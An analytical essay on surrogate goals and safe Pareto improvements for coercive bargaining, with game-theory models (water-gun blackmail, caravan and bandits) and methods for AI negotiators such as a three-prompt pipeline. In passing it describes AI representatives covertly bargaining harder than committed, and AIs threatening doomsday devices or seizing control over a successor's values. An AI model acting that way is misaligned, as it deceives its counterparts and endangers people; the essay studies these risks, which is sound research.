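If U is linear, Bob chooses the goal with the higher average vulnerability. Otherwise, the spread of possible vulnerabilities also matters. Suppose the original goal has a vulnerability of exactly 10, while the surrogate's is equally likely to be 1 or 25, for an average of 13. If U(x) = √x, the original goal is worth about 3.16 to Bob and the surrogate is worth 3, so he threatens the original goal even though he thinks the surrogate is more vulnerable on average. If U(x) = x², the surrogate is worth 313 and the original goal is worth 100, so he threatens the surrogate. More generally, if the original goal's vulnerability is known exactly and there is any chance that the surrogate's is lower, some increasing U will make Bob choose the original goal.

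To get more specific conditions, Baumann assumes that both vulnerabilities are lognormally distributed, which is plausible if each is the product of many independent factors. This means that the logarithm of X is normally distributed with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median of X is then e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). If U(x) = x^a for some positive a,

E[U(X)] = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by a shows that Bob chooses the surrogate if

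μₛ + aσₛ²/2 > μᵢ + aσᵢ²/2

Baumann also considers U(x) = 1 − 1/x, for a threatener who does very badly if the target turns out to be almost invulnerable and gains little from extra vulnerability once it is high. The average of 1/X is exp(−μ + σ²/2), and Bob wants this to be as small as possible, so the condition becomes

μₛ − σₛ²/2 > μᵢ − σᵢ²/2

Bob's uncertainty about the surrogate now makes him less willing to threaten it. If σᵢ = 0.2 and σₛ = 1, he thinks the original goal's vulnerability is probably within about 22% of its median, but the surrogate's could easily differ from its median by a factor of 2.7. The table shows how vulnerable the surrogate has to be, compared with the original goal, before he is willing to threaten it.

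| Bob's utility U(x) | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| x | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| √x | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| x^a, with a close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 1 − 1/x | 1.62 | 2.61 |

In the last case, the surrogate's median vulnerability has to be about 1.6 times the original goal's, and its mean about 2.6 times. Baumann thinks the threatened agent can probably influence μₛ more than σₛ, since σₛ reflects the threatener's own uncertainty. Relying on μₛ could be a problem, because the required increase grows very quickly with σₛ. If σₛ were 2, the surrogate's median would have to be more than 7 times the original goal's. If σₛ were 0.5, it would only have to be 11% higher.

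At these thresholds, Bob expects the same utility from either target. The additional vulnerability only compensates him for the risk of misjudging Alice, so it doesn't make threatening her more attractive than before. But Alice may still be worse off if she really is that vulnerable. How much worse off depends on how her utility changes with her vulnerability, which Baumann leaves out for simplicity.

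Baumann acknowledges that it is also unclear how often U would have such an awkward shape. In the business example, a concession is worth $500 to the threatener, and carrying out the threat costs it $100. If the threatener thinks the agent will give in to burning either 20% or 60% of the time, with equal probability, the threat is worth $20 or $260. The average is $140, the same as if the threatener knew that the agent gives in 40% of the time. A threatener who cares only about its average profit therefore needs no compensation for this kind of uncertainty. The function 1 − 1/x is also extreme because Bob's loss grows without limit as x approaches zero, whereas a real threatener usually can't lose more than the cost of carrying out the threat and any punishment that follows. The severe cases in the table are therefore most relevant to very risk-averse threateners.

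### Doubt, repetition and learning

Neither model covers the possibility that the surrogate goal is fake, because a lognormal variable is never zero and a fake goal has zero vulnerability. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice is only pretending to mind spheres. If U(x) = √x, the surrogate's median vulnerability has to be another 23% higher to make up for this. If U(x) = 1 − 1/x, no increase is enough, because U(x) falls without limit as x approaches zero. The size of the necessary concession therefore depends heavily on how Bob forms his beliefs about Alice's goals. Baumann also points out that the target may know better than the threatener how bad an executed threat would be compared with giving in, but the model of private information covers only the threatener's costs.

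Both models describe a single encounter. If Bob will later threaten other people, he may carry out a threat mainly to impress them, and carrying out a surrogate threat may impress them less. Burning $100 shows that he will pay to keep his word, but not that he will hurt anyone. Unless his future targets also have surrogate goals, that weaker effect would lower θS and make him more likely to threaten the original goal.

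Repetition would also let threateners learn how agents respond to surrogate threats, which would lower σₛ and allow later agents to offer a smaller concession. But threateners can't learn this until some surrogate threats have been made, so the first agents to adopt surrogate goals might have to offer the most. The threatened agent can also learn, raising the discount when threateners ignore the surrogate and lowering it when they don't. A threatener who noticed this would have a reason to make some default threats it would otherwise have avoided, to get a larger discount next time.

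## Whether threats would become more frequent or larger

A surrogate goal can affect whether a threatener makes a threat at all, as well as which target it chooses. If the agent responds to default threats exactly as before, the surrogate only gives the threatener an extra option, which can't make an informed threatener worse off. Threats therefore become at least as attractive as they were, and possibly much more so if the surrogate threat takes far fewer resources to carry out.

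A threatener could easily have less to lose by carrying out a threat against a surrogate goal than one against the original goal. Baumann counts the reactions of third parties and damage to the threatener's reputation among the drawbacks of carrying out a threat, but making a platinum sphere is legal and gives Alice's friends nothing to avenge.

### A blackmail game with a water gun

Suppose Alice's surrogate goal is to avoid being shot with a water gun, which she now minds as much as being shot with a real one. Bob can threaten her with either gun, and he can bind himself to shoot if she refuses or only bluff. The table shows the payoffs, and Alice's are measured by her original goal. If Bob makes no threat, both get 0.

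| | Bob, real gun | Bob, water gun | Alice, real gun | Alice, water gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gives in | 7 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Alice refuses a committed threat | −20 | −1 | −100 | −1 |
| Alice refuses a bluff | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real gun costs Bob 3 even when Alice gives in, perhaps because it is risky to carry one. If r is the chance that she refuses, a committed threat is worth

real gun: 7(1 − r) − 20r = 7 − 27r

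water gun: 10(1 − r) − r = 10 − 11r

With a real gun, a committed threat is better than no threat only if r is below 7/27 (about 26%), but with a water gun it is better as long as r is below 10/11 (about 91%).

When threats against a surrogate are easy to carry out, the people most likely to lose from adopting it are those who already refused often enough to deter threats. If Alice refuses 20% of the time, Bob would have threatened her even without the surrogate goal. The goal cuts her expected loss per committed threat from 28 to 8.2, so she still benefits unless threats become more than three times as frequent. But if she refuses 60% of the time, Bob would not have threatened her with a real gun, because a committed threat is worth −9.2 to him and a bluff −0.2. With the surrogate goal, a committed threat with a water gun is worth 3.4 to him, and her expected loss is 4.6.

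If Bob instead uses a representative that acts on the original payoffs, it treats squirting Alice as a loss of 20 and a successful water-gun threat as a gain of only 7. It therefore threatens her only if r is below 26%, the same threshold as with a real gun. Alice faces no additional threats, and Bob still receives the better payoffs when his representative threatens her.

But Bob has a reason to change these instructions. If Alice refuses 60% of the time, his representative passes up a threat that would be worth 3.4 to him. Some people who would never have considered extortion with a real gun may also be tempted by a water gun. They have no existing policy to preserve and no obvious reason to appoint a representative that follows one. The original payoffs limit the number of threats only if whoever decides whether to threaten has to act on those payoffs.

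### More threats, higher demands and bigger harms

More people can also make credible threats when carrying them out requires little sacrifice. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. A threatener that can't bind itself to follow through could put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, but it may not need one if it would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat.

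Threateners who were already active may raise their demands. According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a larger demand brings in more if it succeeds but carries a greater risk of refusal and war. If a threatener would lose less by carrying out its threat, refusal hurts it less, so it can risk demanding more.

To see how much more, suppose the most Alice would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, and Bob doesn't know it. She refuses a demand of D with probability D/100. If execution costs Bob k, his threat is worth

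D(1 − D/100) − kD/100

which is largest at D = (100 − k)/2. If k falls from 20 to 1, his best demand rises from 40 to 49.5. Alice's average payment rises only from 24 to 25, because she refuses the higher demand more often. But if k had been 60, his demand would have risen from 20 to 49.5 and her average payment from 16 to 25. Cheaper execution therefore raises the target's payments most when the default threat was expensive to carry out.

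Threatened harms can become larger for a different reason. If Alice's surrogate goal has no upper limit on how bad an outcome can be, Bob can threaten her with greater harm, even if each increase takes proportionally more resources. If she minds only whether a sphere of one particular size exists, he may threaten her more often and demand more, but he can't threaten her with anything worse than that sphere.

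*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of a default threat that does have a limit. One person can press a button that destroys another's entire savings of $10,000, at a cost to herself of $500. Baumann's bargaining formula is R = α(T − C)/2, where R is the concession, α is the threat's credibility, T is the threatened harm and C is the cost of carrying it out. If α is 0.5, the threatener can extract $2,375. Suppose the victim has a surrogate goal that can be scaled up, and the threatener offers to spend $2,000 on an outcome that the victim minds as much as losing $40,000. The concession rises to $9,500, which is nearly everything the victim owns. The cost per unit of harm is the same, but the threatened harm is no longer limited to the victim's savings.

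This is a drawback of the continuous, unbounded surrogates that Baumann favours as a way to keep threateners from adding the original goal. A prompt that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote for language models contains a possible compromise. The model should judge the burning of money by how much harm the threatener could have done by spending it on the original threat. Under this rule, burning $2,000 is no worse than burning $500 if the extra $1,500 couldn't have hurt the victim further. If the extra money could have paid for some other harm, the model should count that too, since otherwise the threatener has a reason to threaten that harm directly.

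### The case for neutrality

Baumann objects to threatener-friendly surrogates both because extortionists gain resources and because threats are negative-sum, meaning they destroy more value than they create. The water-gun game suggests that the second objection is weaker when threats target a surrogate. Alice loses 10 whenever she gives in, but Bob gains only 7 if he used a real gun and the full 10 if he used a water gun. The money still goes to an extortionist, though, who might use it to buy a real gun and threaten someone without a surrogate goal. Alice has little reason to consider that person when she chooses her surrogate, so one that is good for her may be too friendly to threateners from everyone else's point of view.

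The argument against threatener-hostile changes is that they invite punishment aimed at the original goal. For example, Bob might announce that he will kill anyone who commits to refusing him.

This argument doesn't apply to a surrogate that is merely hard to threaten. If platinum became unobtainable, the sphere would be useless to Alice, but Bob could still threaten her life on the same terms as before, so he would have no reason to punish her. He would have one only if she also became less responsive to default threats, for example through Baumann's strong commitment not to give in or intrinsic desire to punish extortionists. The small cut in concessions that makes default threats less rewarding is a borderline case, because it leaves a threatener slightly worse off only if he can't use the surrogate instead.

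When the argument does apply, the punishment also has a credibility problem. Once Alice has committed to refusing, Bob gains nothing directly by killing her, so his announcement is another threat that he would rather not carry out. To deter her, he has to bind himself, and she has to find out, before she commits. If she commits first, his only reason to punish her is to discourage others from doing the same. Suppose he loses 20 by punishing her and gains 2 in later threats for each agent he discourages. The punishment would be worthwhile only if it discouraged more than ten agents whom he will threaten himself, and other extortionists would share the benefit without bearing any of the loss.

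A single powerful threatener dealing with many similar agents would keep most of the benefit of punishing them, so it might well be willing to do so. Even a small chance of punishment could outweigh the gains from a hostile policy if the punishment is death or something worse. The argument is therefore a good reason for caution about tough commitments where a few threateners dominate, but a weaker one where there are many.

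Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any tougher measures, so that punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. But a threatener who expects the tougher measures to follow has a reason to punish the adoption of the surrogate, even if the surrogate is neutral by itself. The sequence protects Alice only if threateners don't anticipate it or can't respond in time.

### Keeping surrogate threats expensive

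The most direct way to prevent additional threats is to choose a surrogate goal for which carrying out a threat costs the threatener as much as it would for the original goal. For example, burning $100 costs the threatener the same amount of money as spending $100 on hostile advertisements. If the demand is worth $500, either threat is profitable only if the chance of refusal is below about 83%. A surrogate threat that cost $10 to carry out would be profitable as long as that chance is below about 98%.

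But the money spent is often only part of the cost of carrying out a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues use an example in which someone threatens to hire an assassin for $50,000, and the surrogate threat is to burn $50,000. They explicitly assume that the threatener isn't worried about the police. Suppose instead that the threatener would pay $200,000 to avoid the risk of prison. Burning $50,000 is then a fifth as costly as the assassination, and a demand for $100,000 becomes worthwhile at refusal rates of up to 67% instead of 29%. To match the full cost, the agent would have to respond to a threat to burn $250,000 as it would to a threat to hire the $50,000 assassin.

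Such omissions may be common. In 69 of the 101 scenarios that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote to test surrogate goals, carrying out the default threat would be immoral beyond the economic harm, for example because it involves violence or spreading falsehoods. Burning one's own money avoids this, so a threatener who has scruples or fears the consequences would find it easier to carry out than the stated sums imply. They also note that a default threat may draw in a third party that a simple surrogate threat would leave unaffected. They measured how the threatened agent responds, not whether others threaten it more often. For more complicated cases, they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats compared with default threats, which would be a more direct test of neutrality.

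Unlike running advertisements, burning money also lets a threatener use one fire to threaten many people. Suppose ten business owners have agents that each give in 40% of the time to a threat to burn $100, and each owner's departure is worth $500 to the threatener. Ten separate threats are worth $140 each, or $1,400 in total. If the threatener instead threatens to burn a single $100 unless all ten leave, and each agent takes this as seriously as before, it expects to gain $2,000 and lose at most $100. To prevent this, each agent would have to count only money burned because of its owner alone, so it would need to find out whom else the threatener has threatened.

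If the threatener would naturally lose little by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, the agent can take the threat seriously only if the threatener accepts an additional loss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments of this kind, in which players agree to give up some of their own payoffs so that a substitute game keeps the strategic structure of the original. Each player's new payoffs must equal mv + b, where v is the old payoff, m and b are constants and m is positive. This leaves the player's preferences between gambles unchanged.

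Bob's payoffs with the water gun don't have this form. Since making no threat is worth 0 to him in either game, b has to be 0. Only m = 1 never leaves him worse off, because a larger m would increase his losses and a smaller m would shrink his gains. He would therefore have to burn 3 when Alice gives in, 5 when she refuses a bluff, and 19 when he squirts her. Matching only the loss from execution isn't enough. If he burned 19 after squirting her but kept the full 10 from a success, committed threats would benefit him up to a refusal rate of 33% instead of 26%.

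With all three payments, Bob finds threatening Alice exactly as attractive as he did with a real gun, and Alice receives the whole benefit of the change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a related result for two-player games: if no safe Pareto improvement of this type exists without burning, one that uses burning can make only one player better off. Alice would have to reduce the payments slightly to give Bob a reason to use the water gun. She would also need to know what the real gun would have cost him, and be able to check that he is bound to pay.

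These costs change over time and differ between threateners. Baumann proposes a surrogate that varies with circumstances, which could track these differences. But the rule for choosing it has to use facts that both sides can observe, and a threatener may be able to influence some of them, for instance by stockpiling platinum before making a threat. Baumann hopes that future AI systems could work out the details, or that small errors won't matter much. Baumann also raises the possibility that threateners would explain to their targets how best to set up a surrogate goal, presumably in return for making it slightly more favorable to them. But threateners would have a reason to understate what default threats cost them, since this would get them a surrogate that is cheaper to threaten.

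The threatened agent may not want a perfectly neutral surrogate either, since a rare or well-defended one might attract fewer threats. Threateners who use the same threat on many people may not bother to learn about one agent's unusual goal. Those who would otherwise have made no threat then leave the agent alone, but those who would have threatened it anyway can still use the default threat. A completely effective ban on surrogate threats would have the same result. If Alice and her allies could prevent anyone from making a sphere, Bob would have to go back to threatening her life.

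## Whether the protected agent would bargain harder

Most of the calculations so far assume that the threatened agent gives in as often as before it had a surrogate goal. But once threateners target the surrogate goal, refusing no longer puts the original goal at risk, so whoever sets the agent's policy has a reason to make it refuse more often.

An agent that expects a surrogate goal to make conflict harmless may bargain harder from the start, and a threatener who foresees this may not accept the surrogate at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the harder bargaining to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Its agenda cites Kovařík and Oesterheld for earlier discussions of the problem.

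In the business example, leaving the market costs the owner $700 and the agent gives in to 40% of threats, so a threat to burn money costs the owner $280 on average. Each percentage point off the concession rate saves $7. But if the agent takes the burning of $80 as seriously as $100 of hostile advertisements, the threat to burn is worth $152 to the threatener and the threat to advertise is worth $140. If the agent gives in to fewer than about 37.9% of burning threats, and still to 40% of advertising threats, an informed threatener goes back to threatening advertisements. Those threats cost the owner $1,480 on average. The owner can therefore save about $14 per threat by lowering the concession rate for burning threats to about 37.9%, but loses about $1,200 per threat by lowering it further. If threateners can't tell that the agent has toughened, the owner can save the whole $280.

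### The caravan and the bandits

A small game shows how this could happen. A caravan carries goods worth $10 through a forest where bandits live. Both sides need food, which costs each of them $1, but bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage for free. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest. If it resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides. If the bandits come unarmed, nothing gets trampled, and a caravan that resists keeps everything. The caravan's payoff comes first in each cell.

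| | Armed demand | Unarmed demand | Bandits stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in to armed bandits only | 3, 3 | 9, −1 | 9, 0 |
| Give in to all bandits | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |
| Resist all bandits | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 0 |

Without a surrogate goal, the caravan has no reason to give in to unarmed bandits, so the bandits have no reason to come unarmed. Two kinds of outcome are then stable. In one, the bandits make armed demands and the caravan gives in. In the other, the bandits stay away because the caravan would resist an armed demand at least 60% of the time. An armed demand is worth 3 − 5r to the bandits, where r is the chance of resistance, so they gain nothing from it when r is 0.6 or higher. Suppose armed robbery is the custom.

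Now the caravan commits to treating unarmed bandits as it treats armed ones. If both sides otherwise behave as before, each gets 4 instead of 3. If the caravan would have resisted, it gets 9 instead of −2, and the bandits get −1 instead of −2. Everyone does better in both cases, so this is a safe Pareto improvement.

But the merchant who sends the caravan can also decide whether it resists. If a share u of the bandits come unarmed and the rest carry weapons, the two policies are worth

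resist: 9u − 2(1 − u) = 11u − 2

give in: 4u + 3(1 − u) = 3 + u

The merchant does better by resisting when 10u > 5, that is, when more than half of the bandits come unarmed. The merchant has more reason to stop giving in as the surrogate works better.

Suppose the bandits always ambush the caravan, and the caravan treats armed and unarmed bandits alike. The merchant chooses the caravan's orders and the bandit leader chooses whether to bring weapons, neither knowing what the other has chosen.

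| | Bring weapons | Come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Order the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Order the caravan to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the merchant does, the bandits earn 1 more by coming unarmed. The merchant's best response is to order resistance. These choices are the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1, whereas each would have got 3 if the surrogate had not been an option.

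Nobody gets hurt in this equilibrium, so the merchant has no cause for complaint, but the arrangement leaves the bandits 4 worse off. The definition of a safe Pareto improvement takes the representatives' way of playing as fixed, an assumption that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) still make. Here the merchant chose the caravan's way of playing after learning that the surrogate would be available, so the assumption fails and the bandits' loss doesn't contradict the definition.

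The surrogate is therefore guaranteed to work as intended only if everyone makes all their other decisions as if it did not exist. Suppose the caravan and the bandits have already set out with orders that nobody can change. A fairy that nobody knew existed then offers the merchant and the bandit leader a magic contract that replaces any bloodshed with something milder. They should both sign, since it is too late for either to exploit the contract. If they had known that the fairy was coming, they might have given different orders.

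A merchant might secretly tell a representative to become more aggressive, but the change could also happen without a deliberate decision. As fights become less dangerous, a merchant might start to prefer aggressive representatives, perhaps without noticing. Even if no merchant changes policy, those who happen to employ tougher representatives may prosper and displace the others.

### Selection, repetition and visible plans

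Suppose many merchants and bandit groups meet at random, and more profitable strategies spread. Each round multiplies a strategy's share of its population by e raised to the power of its average payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Bandits always earn 1 more by coming unarmed than by bringing weapons, so the ratio of unarmed to armed bandit groups grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every round.

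If 1% of bandits are unarmed and 1% of caravans resist at the start, resistance almost disappears in the early rounds because most bandits still carry weapons. After nine rounds, the surrogate seems to have worked as intended, since nearly 99% of bandits come unarmed and almost every caravan gives in. But resisting has become much more profitable than giving in, and after three more rounds nearly 99% of caravans resist.

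Repeated dealings between the same two parties can prevent this. If they care about their average payoff over an endless series of encounters, many outcomes are stable, including one where the bandits always come unarmed and the caravan always gives in. The bandits enforce it by being ready to go back to real weapons if the caravan ever resists.

This also works if the merchant cares somewhat less about the future. Suppose each encounter matters δ times as much to the merchant as the one before it, and that after a single refusal the bandits bring weapons forever and the caravan gives in to them. Keeping the arrangement pays 4 every time, while breaking it pays 9 once and 3 thereafter. Keeping it is at least as good if

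4/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 5/6. A merchant who makes the trip every month might easily be that patient, but one who is about to retire is not.

The bandits also need to know which merchant they are dealing with. If they can't tell caravans apart, and a share x of caravans give in only to real weapons, an unarmed demand is worth 4 − 5x to them, compared with 3 for an armed one. Once more than 20% of caravans ignore unarmed demands, the bandits go back to using real weapons against everyone.

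The outcome changes again if the merchant can see what the bandits have committed to before giving orders. If they have committed to coming unarmed, the merchant orders the caravan to resist, and the bandits get −1. If they have committed to bringing weapons, the merchant orders the caravan to give in, and the bandits get 3. The bandits therefore bring weapons, and the surrogate goal makes no difference.

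Partial visibility can be enough to produce this result. Suppose the merchant expects weapons and orders the caravan to give in, but has a chance q of finding out in time if the bandits come unarmed. Coming unarmed is then worth 4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q to the bandits. If q is above 20%, this is less than the 3 they get by coming armed, so they would stay armed.

The most dangerous case is when each side thinks it is committing first. The bandits commit to real weapons, expecting the merchant to see this and give in. The merchant commits the caravan to resisting, expecting the bandits to see this and come unarmed, since they lose less that way if the caravan refuses. Each side gets −2, and the guards face the violence that the surrogate goal was meant to prevent. Schelling's bargaining by letter has the same problem, but here the prospect of a surrogate tempted the merchant to make an incompatible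 commitment.

### When either side can leave

So far the bandits have had no alternative to facing tougher caravans. Suppose they can now disband and become farmers, which is worth 1 to them, and the merchant can give up the route, which is worth 0. If bandits turn up and find no caravan, they lose 1. The table also includes a variant in which rangers replace the bandits. Like the bandits, the rangers demand a share of the goods, but they keep the forest clear of monsters, so the merchant is worse off if they leave.

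| | Bring weapons | Come unarmed | Bandits leave | Rangers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Merchant gives up the route | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The merchant does well against bandits, earning 9 in every equilibrium because the bandits leave. Unarmed robbery is worth 4 − 5r to them, so they prefer farming if the caravan resists at least 60% of the time. In the evolutionary version, the bandits also eventually switch to farming once most caravans resist. After that, the caravans have little reason to stay tough, since resisting is no more profitable than giving in when there are no bandits. If resistance falls below 60%, the bandits may come back.

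In the example with rangers, making the surrogate available leaves both sides worse off. Without it, the rangers bring weapons, the caravan gives in, both get 3, and neither wants to leave. Once the surrogate is available, the rangers would rather come unarmed. The merchant would then rather resist, and the rangers would rather leave than patrol the forest for nothing. Without rangers, the merchant also gives up the route. In the only equilibrium, the merchant therefore gets 0 and the rangers get 1. The same could happen to an investor who would build a bridge if travellers could be made to pay for it.

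The rangers example matters because a party that makes threats may also do something useful. A supplier that threatens to cut off a customer during a price dispute also provides goods the customer wants. If surrogate goals let the customer refuse every demand safely, the supplier may decide not to enter the market, and counting the threats carried out would not reveal this loss.

### Committing to the old refusal rate

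The natural reply is that the merchant should commit to not bargaining harder, and keep that commitment. On this view, an AI that adopts a surrogate goal and immediately modifies itself to resist more has a design flaw, and people who plan to use surrogate goals should build AIs that don't do this.

This reply works only if the merchant commits to more than equal treatment. A merchant who promises only to treat unarmed bandits like armed ones can still order the caravan to resist both. The bandits would then get −1 by coming unarmed, when they could have had 3 by staying armed and letting the merchant know it. They should therefore accept only a stronger commitment, in which the merchant works out how often the caravan should resist if every bandit were armed and keeps to that rate when they come unarmed. In this game the rate is zero, so the bandits can expect 4 by coming unarmed and have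 good reason to do so.

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has a similar structure. A very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. Once the predictor has acted, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, but people who reason this way usually find the closed box empty. Likewise, a merchant who would bargain harder once the bandits were unarmed will usually find them armed. If the temptation to take both boxes doesn't count against taking one, it seems odd to count the merchant's temptation against surrogate goals.

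The comparison is only as good as the bandits' ability to predict the merchant, though. Suppose the merchant secretly orders the caravan to resist unarmed bandits and give in to armed ones, and the bandits find out with probability q and bring weapons. This is worth

9(1 − q) + 3q = 9 − 6q

to the merchant, compared with 4 for keeping the commitment. Cheating therefore pays unless the bandits discover it more than five times in six. If the caravan has to treat all bandits alike, and so resists armed bandits too, cheating is worth only 9 − 11q, and a 46% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. Equal treatment is therefore still useful even though it doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it makes discovery more costly.

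A merchant who does keep the commitment might also build a reputation for it. The bandits would then come unarmed for this merchant's caravans and armed for everyone else's, so the trustworthy merchant would lose less in each robbery and could outcompete the others. But the bandits earn 4 from robbing a trustworthy caravan and only 3 from robbing another, so they might rob trustworthy caravans more often, which could erase the advantage. If they rob other caravans on a fraction a of trips and trustworthy ones on a fraction b, the merchants' average profits are 9 − 6a and 9 − 5b respectively, so the trustworthy merchant does better as long as b is less than 1.2 times a.

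Selection would then favour honest merchants, but only if the bandits can recognise them. To do so, the bandits would need to know whether a caravan resists more often than it would have if nobody had invented surrogate goals. This is much harder for an outsider to verify than whether the caravan has a surrogate goal, which doesn't distinguish honest merchants because every merchant wants its caravans to have one.

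It may even be unclear what the merchant is supposed to commit to. Equal treatment is easy to define, since it compares two responses that the same caravan could give today. The old refusal rate is how often the merchant would refuse if all bandits still carried weapons. For the first few trips, the merchant could look it up in the company's records. But after twenty years, a world where all bandits had kept their weapons would have had more deaths, different trade routes, and perhaps a different merchant. It is hard to see what a commitment to follow that merchant's policy would mean in practice. Very capable AIs that can inspect one another's reasoning might be able to make such commitments, but they might also come up with surrogate goals by themselves, which would make it less valuable to work out the details for them now.

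The objection and the reply therefore each seem correct, but about different situations. A single AI that handles all of its principal's dealings might well settle on a refusal rate and keep to it. Thousands of institutions that keep choosing new AI representatives and competing with one another seem less likely to do so. The objection leaves open that surrogate goals sometimes work, but the reply doesn't show that they usually would, and how often the favourable situations would arise is still an open question.

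### Giving the decision to someone who minds the surrogate

The merchant is tempted to bargain harder because the merchant loses nothing in a fight with unarmed bandits. An agent that really minds the surrogate outcome has no such temptation. After Alice adopts U′, she judges everything by it, including any proposal to become tougher. Refusing Bob seems as risky to her as it did before, so she has no new reason to refuse him. If she changes her goals at once and makes all her later decisions by the new ones, the problem affects only decisions she made before the change.

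The order of decisions therefore matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent that adopts the surrogate goal first has a stake in the coming threats when it sets its demands. If it sets its demands first, expecting to adopt a surrogate goal later, it has no such stake and may demand too much. The agenda quotes an example from Oesterheld about someone who will hand their resources over in twenty years to an AI with a surrogate goal. If knowing this changes many of their decisions in the meantime, such as how they train their AI systems, the surrogate goal may come too late to prevent tougher bargaining. The Center has proposed two conditions, participation independence and foreknowledge independence, to define precisely what it would mean for demands not to rise.

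A principal who doesn't want to adopt the surrogate goal personally can hire someone whose pay depends on it. Suppose two parties to a dispute each send a lawyer to negotiate. They agree by contract to pay the lawyers only according to the payoffs of the modified game, in which a harmless clash counts as a disaster. The lawyers may know that their clients don't mind the clash, but each still has a reason to avoid it, even if the client begs them never to give in.

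The ban on other payments is essential. Suppose the merchant's negotiator receives a fixed fee plus a tenth of the caravan's score. Unarmed bandits are scored as if they were armed, so giving in to them scores 3 and resisting scores −2. Resisting therefore costs the negotiator 0.5 but gains the merchant 5. If the merchant could secretly pay the negotiator 1 to resist, both would be better off and the arrangement would collapse.

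The merchant could also hire a more aggressive negotiator. This may be difficult, because a lawyer's aggressiveness is hard to judge in advance and many people would just use their usual lawyer. But people may be better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, and a market that rewards results may already favour such lawyers. These pressures are probably weakest in an isolated dispute, where the parties have had no time to adapt to the surrogate and won't get to choose again. One-off interactions are therefore the most promising place to use surrogate goals, although they lack the repeated contact that would let the bandits punish a caravan for cheating.

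Another way to preserve the scale of the incentives is to change the principals' own payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken. In the original game, both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. In the replacement game, both get −2 if both dare and 4 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 3. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because these are the players' real payoffs, someone who ignores the arrangement and considers only what the players really gain or lose still has the same reasons to dare or swerve. For instance, both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares one time in six.

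A surrogate goal changes the principal's payoffs much less evenly. When the bandits come unarmed, the merchant's payoff from giving in rises from 3 to 4, but the payoff from resisting rises from −2 to 9. If an undisturbed trip is worth 9 and giving in is worth 4, the payoff from resisting would have to be about −0.17 to keep the original proportions. The merchant would therefore have to forfeit a little over $9 each time the caravan successfully resisted unarmed bandits. Forfeiting just over $5 would be enough to make giving in the better choice. In either case the guards would come home safely, but the merchant would have to commit to the payment before the bandits decided whether to come armed.

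### AI agents that know the threat is harmless

An AI representative, and not only its principal, might bargain harder. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model may be less inclined to give in to a surrogate threat if it knows that carrying out the threat won't really harm the user. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt could also affect the model in other ways, for example by making it answer in the style of a game theory text.

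Their remedy divides the work between three separate prompts. In the first, the model judges whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, in the second the model translates it into the default threat that the threatener would otherwise have made, so that a threat to burn $100 becomes a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertisements. In the third, the model sees only the translated threat, with no mention of surrogate goals, and responds to it. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond as it would to a real threat, because the third prompt is the same as it would be for a real threat. Doing all three steps in one long chain of reasoning would not guarantee this, since the model could still see the original message when deciding how to respond.

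Another of their methods is to record how the original model responds to default threats, then fine-tune it (train it further) to give the same responses to the corresponding surrogate threats. This comes fairly close to a commitment to the old refusal rate, since the recorded responses date from before the model had a surrogate goal. But it preserves the old policy only if the principal had not already chosen a tougher model in anticipation, and only until the principal replaces the model.

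The three-prompt method is more exposed to later changes, because it makes the model respond to surrogate threats however it would currently respond to default threats. Once most threateners use the surrogate, the owner can make the model tougher towards both kinds of threat at little risk. In the business example, conceding costs the owner $700. Refusing costs $2,000 if the threat was to run advertisements, but nothing if it was to burn money. Always refusing is therefore cheapest when fewer than 35% of threats involve advertisements, at least until the threateners notice. An owner who updates the model every few months and keeps whichever version loses the least money could end up with that policy without ever deciding to abandon the surrogate goal.

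## When both sides would agree to take part

If every party adopts a safe Pareto improvement and otherwise bargains as before, all of them do at least as well as they would have without it. But any party may refuse to adopt it, as the bandits did when they expected tougher caravans.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A plans to demand a 50% share whatever happens. B plans to demand 80%, and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. To avoid this, each AI could add a clause to its plan: if the other has the same clause and their demands clash, both will try to seize control without doomsday devices. The demands stay at 50% and 80%, but a clash is now far less destructive. This kind of arrangement is called renegotiation.

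### Three reasons to refuse

A might leave the clause out for fear that B, no longer facing a catastrophe, would join and raise its demand to 90%. A can guard against this by renegotiating only if B's demand stays at 80%.

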